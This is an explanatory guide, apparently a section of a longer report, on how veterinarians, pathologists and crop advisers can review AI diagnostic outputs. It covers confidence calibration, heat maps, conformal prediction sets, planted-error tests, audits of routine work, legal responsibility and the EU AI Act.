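Sorting wins here because five minutes is long enough to get new evidence. It depends on the software selecting the right photographs. If *w* of the 60 selected photographs have a wrong diagnosis, the number of wrong diagnoses sent out is

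(60 − *w*) + 0.3*w* + 0.05(60 − *w*) = 63 − 0.75*w*

The three terms are the errors nobody reviews, the errors that pass review, and the correct diagnoses that the officer changes to wrong ones. A random selection would contain about 12 wrong diagnoses and leave 54, which is worse than a quick look at every case. Sorting is better than the quick look only if the selection contains at least 19 wrong diagnoses.

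The count also gives all mistakes equal weight. Under sorting, 240 growers receive an unchecked diagnosis, and 30 of those diagnoses are wrong. The service could reserve some of the 60 places for cases where a mistake would be expensive, even if the software is confident, such as advice not to spray when blight is spreading nearby.

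## Choosing what the reviewer sees: confidence, explanations and alternatives

Sending an officer only the photographs with the lowest confidence scores works if the wrong diagnoses get low scores. Many products also show reviewers the score, often with a heat map or a list of other possible diagnoses, to help them decide when to doubt the AI. Each of these can help, but can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

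### What a confidence number means

An image classifier gives every diagnosis on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In the usual conversion, softmax, the percentage for diagnosis *i* with raw score *z*ᵢ is

confidence in *i* = e^*z*ᵢ / (sum of e^*z* over all the diagnoses)

Suppose a crop app has three options, early blight, bacterial spot and a healthy leaf, with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Taking the exponential of each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Early blight's share of the total is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 94%, so the app displays "early blight, 94%".

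This calculation does not guarantee that such answers are right 94% of the time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, call softmax scores a heuristic at best, because modern neural networks do not produce well-calibrated ones by default. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs it gives at 80% confidence are right. To check this, a service takes outputs for which it has reference diagnoses, groups them by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 leaf photographs.

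| Stated confidence | Photographs | Right | Wrong | Wrong if the confidence were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 420 (70%) | 180 | 60 |
| 70% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 | 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 45 (45%) | 55 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 645 | 355 | 200 |

An adviser who checks only the outputs with confidence below 80% sees 400 photographs and 175 of the 355 errors. The other 180 errors, just over half, go to growers unchecked. That is three times as many as the adviser would expect from the displayed confidence of 90%. If the adviser corrects 60% of the errors in the checked group, the service as a whole catches 30% of its errors.

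The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the outputs. Here it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 15.5 percentage points. A buyer should still ask for each group's figures, because the gap in the most confident group matters most when reviewers skip confident outputs. A group of 50 outputs is enough to tell 70% accuracy from 90%, since the measured accuracy will usually be within about 13 points of the true value.

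Even well-calibrated confidence scores help an adviser choose which photographs to check only if confident outputs are right much more often than doubtful ones. The service could accurately relabel its top group "70%", but then every photograph would fall below the adviser's limit of 80%. An app that displayed 64.5% on every photograph would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the adviser choose between them.

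### Why confidence misleads on poor images

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −2, −5 and −6 also give early blight 94%, even if they come from a blurred photograph of herbicide damage that matches none of the three options well. The app divides 100% among the diagnoses on its list, even when the true one is missing.

A vendor can correct confidence scores by checking them against known cases, but the correction holds only for similar images. Diagnoses scored at 90% may be right nine times in ten on clear photos of leaves, but shadow or blur may hide the lesions and reduce accuracy more than it reduces the score. The same can happen when a dog is rotated in an X-ray, and such faults were common in the X-rays that Ma and colleagues tested. A clinic or advisory service therefore has to check calibration on its own images, including the poor ones.

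The model in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the 2025 experiment with radiographers, had this problem. It was trained on a public collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays and did well on other images from that collection, but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. It classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence. Twenty-one examinations are too few to measure calibration, but a reviewer who skipped every result with confidence above 99% would have missed that error.

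### How people respond to the number

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested badly calibrated confidence displays on 126 members of the public, who had to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups.

| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
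|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Understated confidence led people to reject correct advice, and overstated confidence led them to accept wrong advice. Either error reduced the benefit by about 40% or more. Only 26% of those who saw overstated confidence noticed that it was too high.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often and ended up no more accurate. Correcting the AI's confidence scores is therefore safer than warning reviewers about them.

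People can learn to correct for an AI's misstated confidence if they find out straight away whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. Over 50 answers from an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of the first ten correctly and 87% of the last ten. When high confidence instead meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

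Vets and crop advisers rarely get such quick feedback outside training. The AI's signal was also unusually clear, since a perfect judge could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In the leaf example, however much reviewers practised with the number, they could not use it to tell the 180 errors stated at 90% from the 420 correct answers with the same score. A software update that changes the scores could also make a reviewer's learned correction wrong.

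The AI's confidence also affects how sure people feel of their own judgement. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped working with it, which left most of them worse at judging their own accuracy. An overconfident display could therefore weaken a rule that vets should refer cases they feel unsure about.

Specialists, too, respond to a model's confidence score. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the AI's stated certainty had more influence than anything else on whether radiologists changed their diagnosis of a suspicious breast lesion. A heat map alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heat map with a certainty level improved it by 2.8%. Most of the veterinary pathologists in Bertram's survey also said confidence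 values had influenced them.

This influence becomes harmful when the AI is confidently wrong. The hospital clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues saw a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy. In an exploratory comparison, accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among doctors. Vets without specialist training in reading X-rays may be similarly vulnerable.

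### Confidence in words

When a chatbot writes "this is almost certainly pancreatitis" or "I am 90% confident", it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its answer, so they need not match any measured success rate. Li and Steyvers cite research showing that large language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, and Li, Yang and colleagues note that some models give wrong answers with high confidence.

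A clinic can check verbal confidence the same way it checks percentages, by grouping diagnoses by the phrase used. If "highly suggestive of" came before 40 diagnoses and 26 of them were right, the phrase has meant 65% accuracy at that clinic so far. The clinic also has to count answers with no hedge, since a vet may read a plain statement as certain. A new model version or a differently worded question can change the phrasing, so the clinic should settle on one version and one wording before it starts counting. Until it has the figures, it could ask the chatbot to leave out its confidence and list the findings for and against each diagnosis, which the vet can compare with the record.

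### Heat maps and the pull of wrong advice

A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. If the AI diagnoses a fracture and the map highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, the reviewer has good reason to reject the diagnosis. But most wrong answers don't come with such an obvious clue.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether explanations reduce the influence of wrong advice. Their 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, and eight of the 30 suggested ratings were wrong. Some radiologists could open only the suggestion, some could also open a heat map, and some could open the heat map plus a chart of how features such as the lesion's shape had supposedly affected the rating. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion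 was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the type of explanation nor videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI made a significant difference to their errors.

Radiologists were right 61% of the time when they left the suggestion unopened, so wrong suggestions probably did harm. The comparison is rough because they tended to skip the suggestion when a breast was clearly normal or clearly abnormal. The explanations failed even though radiologists looked at some of them. They opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

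A better reason may be that the heat map could not reveal most of the errors. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single category, and a map shows where a suspicious area is without showing how suspicious it is. A senior radiologist drew the maps by hand, so they may have been clearer than a real model's. An overlay on a dog's abdomen would have the same limitation if the AI highlighted the right loop of bowel but misjudged whether it was obstructed.

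In the 2025 radiography experiment, the heat maps themselves did some harm. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers judged each X-ray by itself, then with a heat map, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

| Share of right answers | Alone | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59% | 53% | 49% |
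| Radiographers, AI right | 51% | 53% | 65% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 69% | 66% | 64% |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the drop in accuracy occurred after participants saw the heat map but before they saw the diagnosis. On examinations with an abnormality, the heat map significantly lowered accuracy, and the diagnosis then raised it above the starting level. Students reported changing their minds after 24% of heat maps and 33% of diagnoses, compared with 14% and 19% for qualified radiographers.

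The experiment cannot show that the percentage itself helped, because it always appeared with the diagnosis. Participants also saw the diagnosis only after viewing every image in the examination, which may explain part of the improvement. Many of them took part on their phones. Still, the results suggest that a clinic shouldn't assume a heat map is harmless just because it contains no diagnosis.

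### Explanations that the reviewer can check

Explanations often increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy to 49.8%, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of AI output did not significantly affect how radiologists assessed lung nodules. The radiologists changed the nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments but became more confident in 75.

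Some kinds of explanation look more promising. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, similar cases and explanations based on recognisable medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and measured results. Heat maps and related methods more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The review describes the evidence as methodologically fragile, so it supports testing similar cases first but doesn't prove that they work.

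A plausible reason for the difference is that reviewers can check a similar case against the animal or plant in front of them. People also catch more errors when spotting them takes no specialist knowledge, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Suppose software recommends 110 mg of a drug for a dog that weighs 22 pounds. If the explanation shows the calculation, "22 kg × 5 mg/kg = 110 mg", the vet can see at once that the software has mistaken pounds for kilograms, whereas "This dose is appropriate for the dog's size and condition" gives the vet nothing to check.

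Showing reviewers similar cases can also mislead them. If an app diagnoses early blight and shows three photographs of early blight, a grower's leaf will probably resemble at least one of them, even if the diagnosis is wrong. The adviser learns more from confirmed photographs of both early blight and bacterial spot, with the features that separate them. A written reason is easier to check if it cites a particular blood result or a line in a treatment guide that the vet can open with one click.

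Marking the relevant area of an image may help people who don't know where to look. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Marks on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists, who are in a similar position to vets in general practice. Morton gives no separate result for wrong advice, when marks are most likely to do harm. Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*, gave dental students X-rays of five teeth with or without AI marks. The two groups differed significantly on only one tooth, which the AI had marked wrongly, and students who saw the mark tended to agree with it.

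None of these explanations helps much when the service misses a finding, because there is nothing to mark or explain. A display can help by showing how often the service misses that finding next to the words "not detected".

### Sets of possible diagnoses

Instead of a single answer, software can display a set of diagnoses with a stated chance that the true one is among them. The method for building such sets, conformal prediction, works with any model that scores each diagnosis, even if the scores are badly calibrated. For sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, a vendor or clinic would:

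1. Collect cases with reference diagnoses that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, subtract the model's confidence in the true diagnosis from 1. The result is high if the model gave the true diagnosis little weight.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, include every diagnosis with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 15%.

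With *n* cases and an accepted miss rate of *α*, the position to take in step 3 is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes the same procedure for skin lesions, using about 500 cases.

Suppose a vomiting dog's scores are 50% for gastritis, 30% for obstruction, 12% for pancreatitis and 8% for a tumour. The set is gastritis and obstruction. If obstruction scored 95%, the set would contain only obstruction, so the size of the set indicates how uncertain the model is.

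If the new dog comes from the same kind of patients as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the results are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes its true diagnosis.

This guarantee is an average over all cases. If the sets for 900 dogs with common diseases contain the right diagnosis 94% of the time, the sets for 100 dogs with rare diseases could contain it only 54% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee fails if the new images are worse than those used to build the sets.

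*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too small a collection of cases. The 90% is also an average over all the collections a clinic might have gathered. If many clinics each used 19 cases, about one in 20 would get sets that contain the true diagnosis less than 77% of the time. With 499 cases, that figure would be about 88%.

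### What people did with the sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested such sets on 450 members of the public, who identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments and types of names in sentences. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with sets of varying size than with a fixed list of the model's top three answers, although both contained the right answer about equally often. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. Accuracy fell to 56.9% with a less efficient method that produced slightly larger sets.

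The model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time on the same task, so people often picked the wrong answer from a set that contained the right one. About 92% of the sets contained the right answer, and people chose from the set 92% of the time, but these matching rates do not mean that people knew when to choose an answer outside the set.

Prediction sets seem most useful on hard images. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an experiment in which 599 people labeled images, some of them degraded. On degraded images that were still easy, people were right 80% of the time with a set and 90% with a single answer. On one group of hard, degraded images, they were right 45% of the time with a set, 24% without AI and 17% with a single answer, so the single answer made them less accurate. On another group, where the sets averaged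 91 labels, people did about as well without AI as with a set. The sets still usually contained the right label on these images, but a vendor can't assume they would for a grower's photographs.

In medicine, showing doctors a list of possible diagnoses carries a risk of commission errors. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave doctors 16 written cases and showed some of the doctors an AI's list of ten diagnoses for each case. In the eight cases where the list left out the right diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses written by doctors who saw the list matched an entry on it, about 15 points more than among doctors who had not seen it. The lists had no stated probability of including the right diagnosis, but even a set designed to include it 90% of the time leaves it out one time in ten. Reviewers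 therefore need a visible "none of these" option and a reason to use it.

Long prediction sets are also a problem. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical cells reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A vet who sees "gastritis or obstruction" can't tell whether obstruction scored 16% or 49%, and at 14% it would not appear. A dangerous diagnosis should therefore stay on the screen until the evidence makes it unlikely enough to ignore, even if it scores below the set's cutoff.

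### What to show a vet, a pathologist and a crop adviser

A vet in general practice would probably benefit most from a mark on each reported finding and a measured accuracy for that finding in similar patients. The experiment with non-radiologists gives the marks some support. The case for measured accuracy rests on the experiments with miscalibrated confidence, whose participants were not vets. For a dog with a suspected obstruction, the display could read "segmental distension not detected; about 1 in 11 such dogs still has it", based on the earlier calculation for a group with 25% prevalence. It should also list conditions the service doesn't assess, warn about a rotated or badly exposed image, and suggest a repeat X-ray or an ultrasound. It should not show only "normal, 97%", because that reassures the vet where these services have been weakest.

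Software that helps pathologists count dividing cells should make it easy to hide its marks on the tissue. Bertram's pathologists counted more accurately with marks and confidence values together, so there is no good evidence for removing the values, but that experiment can't separate their effect from that of the marks. A laboratory could compare displays with and without confidence values on its own slides. To help reviewers catch omissions, the software could also show cells that just missed the threshold for a mark, alongside similar cells that antibody staining has confirmed as dividing or not. The review by Ud Din and colleagues offers modest support for showing these comparison cells. When the count is close to a prognostic cutoff, the display should show which uncertain cells would move the tumour across it.

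A crop adviser often works from a poor photograph of a plant that someone can still go and inspect. In that case, a short set of possible diseases is more suitable than one confident answer. The experiment with degraded images supports this choice, though its participants were labelling everyday objects. For each disease in the set, the app should show confirmed field photographs, the sign that would distinguish it and whether it needs a different treatment. If the set is early blight and bacterial spot, the adviser has to determine which disease it is before recommending a fungicide. A further check matters less when the possible diseases call for the same product. If the set grows beyond three or four diseases, the app should ask for more leaves or a laboratory sample instead of listing them all.

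## Testing the review, auditing it in use, and who is responsible

Once a clinic has settled on a workflow and a display, it can use a planted-error test to find out how many of the model's errors its own vets catch. In this test, vets review a mix of AI outputs, some of which the organiser knows to be wrong and the rest right.

### Building a planted-error test

A practice could proceed like this:

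1. Collect old cases whose reference diagnosis comes from something other than the image, such as surgery or a laboratory culture. Cases from another practice are best, because nobody will remember the animals.
2. Run the current version of the model on them and sort its outputs into right and wrong.
3. Pick about 30 wrong outputs, in the proportions in which the model makes each kind of error, and add correct ones until the share of errors matches the model's usual rate.
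4. Split the cases into two halves. Half of the vets see the AI output for the first half and read the second half alone, and the other vets do the reverse.
5. Write down what will count as a catch before anyone starts.
6. Tell the vets the reference diagnoses once everyone has finished.

The model's own errors make better test cases than invented ones. An invented error may be cruder than any the model makes, or it may be on a clear X-ray that the model would never misread. In both cases, the test will overstate how well the vets catch the model's errors.

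Collecting real errors takes many cases. In an experiment that Heinlein describes, Pomerantz and colleagues ran Vetology's software on 56 sets of chest X-rays with confirmed lung nodules or masses and 32 normal sets. The software missed 25 of the 56 and raised two false alarms. That would be enough misses to test how vets handle them, but not enough false alarms. The 27 errors also make up 31% of the collection. To bring that down to 10%, the organiser would need 243 correct outputs, and the collection has only 61.

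The share of test cases with errors matters because people searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. A vet who finds a mistake in every third report will start looking for the next one, and the test will overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. A realistic error rate requires more cases. If 10% of cases contain errors, each vet must read 300 cases to see 30 errors. At four minutes a case, that takes 20 hours, or 100 minutes a week over 12 weeks.

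Step 4 pairs every wrong output with an unaided review of the same case, so the clinic can distinguish automation bias from a lack of skill. It also balances out any effect of practice, which Marzahl's experiment could not do.

A vet with a real patient can get more evidence, so the test should allow for that. A test that offers only the X-ray measures only skill at reading X-rays. Each case should come with the history, examination findings and blood results, and the organiser can provide the ultrasound or repeat X-ray only if the vet asks. A vet who sees the model's wrong reading of "no obstruction", asks for the ultrasound and interprets the ultrasound correctly has caught the error.

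Test cases must not affect real animals or fields. Because the pathologist never meets the animal, a pathology laboratory can slip old slides into the day's queue under invented case numbers, as long as the software stops the reports from leaving the building. A clinic should keep test cases in a separate list, because a planted "normal" for a dog in the next room could delay the dog's surgery. On a dairy farm, a false alert about a healthy cow wastes a few minutes if someone stops any treatment, but hiding a true alert leaves a sick cow without care, so tests of omission errors there should use old records. An advisory service can show its advisers potted plants with laboratory-confirmed diseases, along with the app's wrong answers, so that no grower receives the advice.

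### Whether to warn the reviewers

A vet who is told that some of today's reports are wrong will read them more carefully than usual. That raises the catch rate and probably the false override rate too, because the vet starts to doubt correct reports. The experts in Marzahl's study had no such warning, which is closer to ordinary work.

If tests are kept completely secret, staff who discover one may resent it and may later dismiss a real error as another test. A reasonable compromise is to announce the testing policy once, without dates or numbers. Airport security works in a similar way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners know this, and they learn right after responding whether the weapon was real. A clinic should also promise to use individual results for training and not for discipline, or vets will learn to override anything doubtful whenever they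 suspect a test.

The clinic can compare reading times to check how much the test changed vets' behaviour. If they spend four minutes on a test case and 90 seconds on an ordinary one, the test measures what they can do when they take care. That is still useful, because errors they miss after four careful minutes call for training or a specialist, not just more time.

### How many cases it takes

Small tests give very rough estimates of the catch rate. The table shows the range of true catch rates consistent with a measured rate of 80%, using a 95% Wilson interval.

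| Planted errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

A vet who catches all 20 errors in a test could still be missing one error in seven in general. If a vet misses a share *m* of all errors, the chance of missing none in 20 is (1 − *m*)^20, which is about 5% when *m* is 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the vet would have to catch 59 out of 59.

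Comparing two workflows takes more cases again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *a* and *b*, each workflow needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

planted errors. For 60% and 80% this gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or 79 errors for each workflow. With only 30 each, results of 18 and 24 would fit a true difference anywhere from 3 points in favour of the first workflow to 43 points in favour of the second. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 errors each, which is beyond most practices. A clinic that only wants to know whether its own catch rate is above 60% needs a little over 40 if the true rate is 80%.

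These numbers hold only if the answers are independent. Eight vets who review the same ten errors produce 80 answers, but these aren't fully independent, because an error that is easy for one vet tends to be easy for the others. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of vets who see each error and *r* measures how alike their answers are. If *r* is 0.2, the 80 answers count as 80 / 2.4, or about 33, independent answers. An organiser with a fixed amount of staff time should therefore use many different errors and have fewer vets read each one.

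The test also needs to count the correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose vets review 30 wrong outputs and 270 correct ones, fix 24 of the errors and spoil 14 of the correct answers. The error rate falls from 10% to 6.7% (20 in 300), but this is weak evidence that review helped. If review made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would still turn up about one time in seven. Even a test that takes 20 hours per vet can fail to show whether review reduces errors, so it makes sense to combine results from repeated tests.

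### Why one early test is not enough

Tests of the review also need to be repeated because reviewers' behaviour changes as they use the AI. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They split the effect of an AI into parts that a single early test would combine. In this invented example, four groups of vets read the same kind of case in the same month.

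| Group of vets | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the AI | 70% |
| Use it for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it for six months | 76% |
| Used it for six months and have just lost access | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 points, and is the only effect a test in the first week would have measured. The habituation effect is the change with repeated use, here −4 points. Together they add up to the global effect of 6 points, which is what the clinic gets. The skilling effect compares people who have lost the AI with people who never had it, and the −4 here would mean that the vets had become worse at reading X-rays alone.

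Wang and Baiocchi point out that a benefit can shrink because people may come to accept everything or to ignore everything, and they recommend interviews to find out which. Tracking the catch rate and the false override rate can also help distinguish the two. If both rates fall, vets are accepting more of whatever the AI produces, and if both rise, they are rejecting more of it.

One common trial design randomly decides, case by case, whether to show the reviewer the AI's output. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically why this can give misleading results. In one of their models, the more often a reviewer has recently seen the AI's output, the more likely the reviewer is to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose full exposure adds 20 percentage points to agreement. In a long trial that shows the output in half of the cases, the habit develops only half as far, so agreement is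 10 points lower than in ordinary use. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the extra agreement in ordinary use helps in nine cases out of ten and harms in one. The trial therefore understates accuracy in ordinary use by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. On the same assumptions, it overstates the share of AI errors that reviewers catch by 10 points. A clinic could therefore have higher overall accuracy than the trial indicated, while its vets missed more of the AI's errors.

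That model is deliberately simple, and other habits are possible. In a second pattern, reviewers agree less each time they see the AI make a mistake. This requires quick feedback, so it fits a dairy farmer who walks out and finds the cow healthy better than a vet who never hears from the owner again. In a third pattern, experience teaches reviewers to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. The paper contains no new data on real reviewers, so it can't show which pattern is most common. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, who rejected fewer and fewer of the AI's flags over two years, could fit the first or the third.

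Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. Comparing these groups in the same month separates the effects in the table from other changes, such as a new mix of patients. In their simulations of the first model, the design needed at least about 175 reviewers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the habit was as strong as the one above, and about 3,700 when it was a quarter as strong. A large veterinary group or a national extension service might be able to enrol 175. Because colleagues influence each other, a veterinary group would have to assign whole clinics rather than individual vets.

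A single practice can plant ten errors a month instead. If its reviewers' true catch rate is 80%, they will catch five or fewer in only about one month in 30. If the rate has dropped to 60%, they will do so in 37% of months, and the practice has a 75% chance of seeing at least one such month within three months. Even if the rate stays at 80%, the practice has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the right response to a low month is to run a larger test before drawing conclusions about the staff.

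### Auditing everyday work

Planted errors show how vets respond only to the mistakes that the organiser thought to include. An audit of real cases can find others. For each case, the software should store the vet's first opinion (if the workflow asks for one), the AI output exactly as it appeared, the model version, the final decision, the time spent, and any further test the vet ordered before deciding. Wang and Baiocchi note that a service can also record what the AI would have recommended on cases where its output is hidden from the vet. If each vet reads some X-rays without AI every month, comparing those readings with the hidden outputs shows how often the vet disagrees with the model when its output can't influence the reading.

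Someone then has to re-read a random sample without seeing the AI output or the first vet's decision. The sample has to include cases where the vet agreed with the AI, because those cases contain the commission and omission errors. The following example uses an invented quarter with 2,000 X-ray studies.

| | AI output accepted | AI output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the quarter | 1,800 | 200 |
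| Studies re-read | 100 | 50 |
| Final decisions that were wrong | 6 | 20 |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the quarter | 108 | 80 |

The other 30 of the 50 changed outputs were good corrections, which scales up to about 120 for the whole quarter. If the AI had been right wherever the vet's change was wrong, the AI made 228 errors and the vets caught 120 of them, a catch rate of 53%. The vets also wrongly changed 80 of its 1,772 correct outputs, a false override rate of 4.5%. Review therefore cut errors from 228 to 188. An audit that looked only at changed outputs would have missed 108 of those 188.

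The six errors in 100 accepted outputs are consistent with a true error rate of 3% to 12%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. Allowing for chance in the other sample would widen that range. At four minutes per study, the re-reading takes ten hours a quarter. The clinic can get a better estimate by combining results from several quarters, as long as the model hasn't changed in between.

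A second reading can find only what the X-ray shows, so the audit should also trace what happened to the patients. Surgery and necropsy establish the diagnosis in some cases, and a culture does so for many infections. If a vomiting dog went home with a "normal" report, the clinic can phone the owner a week later. The call takes little time and also reaches owners who took their dogs to another clinic. The clinic should call all of these owners or a random selection, because those who call without being asked are not typical.

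A dairy farmer can use the treatment book to find omission errors, by listing every cow treated for mastitis in the last three months and checking how many the system had flagged first. An advisory service can ask growers to leave one strip unsprayed, return to a random set of fields ten days after its advice, and take samples for the laboratory.

When an audit finds a harmful error, Cohen and Gordon recommend a root-cause analysis, a systematic search for where the decision went wrong, and would like practices to share the results in a national database. After a missed obstruction, the practice might ask whether the X-ray was good enough, whether the AI report mentioned the bowel, whether the vet read the report before looking at the image, and whether anyone had arranged a recheck. If the practice concludes only that the vet should have been more careful, the same error will probably happen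 again.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign in the log, visible before anyone re-reads a case, is an override rate that falls towards zero. Vets correct an error by overriding the model, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the model's error rate. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and vets override 2% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistakes. The override rate may also fall because the model has improved, which a clinic can check by running the new version on its old test cases.

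Review times are harder to interpret. Five seconds is too short to compare two views of a dog's abdomen, but the vet may have studied the X-ray before opening the report. A long time may only mean that the vet left the report open during a phone call. A better measure is whether the vet opened every image before accepting the output. A clinic can also look at the last hour of the day, when a drop in both review time and overrides suggests that tired vets are accepting reports without checking them carefully.

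Large differences between reviewers also deserve attention. If one vet overrides 3% of the AI's outputs and a colleague overrides 15%, at least one of them is probably handling the AI badly, unless their caseloads differ, for example because one sees emergencies and the other sees routine dental patients. Giving both vets the same 20 archived cases will show whether the difference comes from the vets or their patients.

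If a vet's recorded first opinion matches the AI's in 98% of cases, but matched it in only 75% when the AI's output was kept hidden, the vet has probably found a way to see the output before recording an opinion.

### Who answers for a missed error

In law and professional ethics, the vet is usually responsible. Heinlein explains that veterinary practice acts, the laws that define what a vet may do, regulate how a licensed vet uses a tool but not the tool itself. Under the American Veterinary Medical Association's ethical principles, as quoted by Cohen and Gordon, a vet who consults a colleague remains primarily responsible for the case. That responsibility passes only through referral to another veterinarian, so a vet can't transfer it to software.

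A court would typically compare the vet with an average, reasonably prudent and competent vet in the community, and would hold a specialist to the standard of that specialty. The profession has not yet settled what a prudent vet does with an AI report. Cohen and Gordon ask whether such a report is a consultation, which would require the owner's consent, or another test, like a blood count. They worry that a court will decide the matter in the first serious lawsuit, before the profession does. Heinlein adds that vets have no common standard for when they must tell clients that they used AI, and urges state boards to set rules. Until they do, a vet's best protection is probably a record of what the AI reported, what else the vet checked and why the vet agreed.

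Cohen and Gordon also adapt a scheme from the Canadian Association of Radiologists that ties liability to the amount of automation. The vet is liable as long as a vet reviews every AI interpretation. If the AI reads alone and a vet sees only the positive or inconclusive results, the vet and the AI share liability. If no vet is expected to review the output, liability moves to the AI, which in practice must mean the company behind it. This is a proposal, not law. Under it, if a clinic let software sort its cases, the vendor would be partly responsible for an unreviewed "normal", whereas today the vet would most likely be solely responsible.

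In the US, federal law forbids using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label, and EU law likewise requires users to follow the label's conditions. A grower who sprays at twice the permitted rate has no defence in saying that an app recommended it. An adviser who passed on the recommendation may also face a claim for negligence or breach of contract, depending on the country and the terms of service. The label gives the reviewer an independent check on the crop, the dose and the waiting time before harvest, but not on the diagnosis.

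### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

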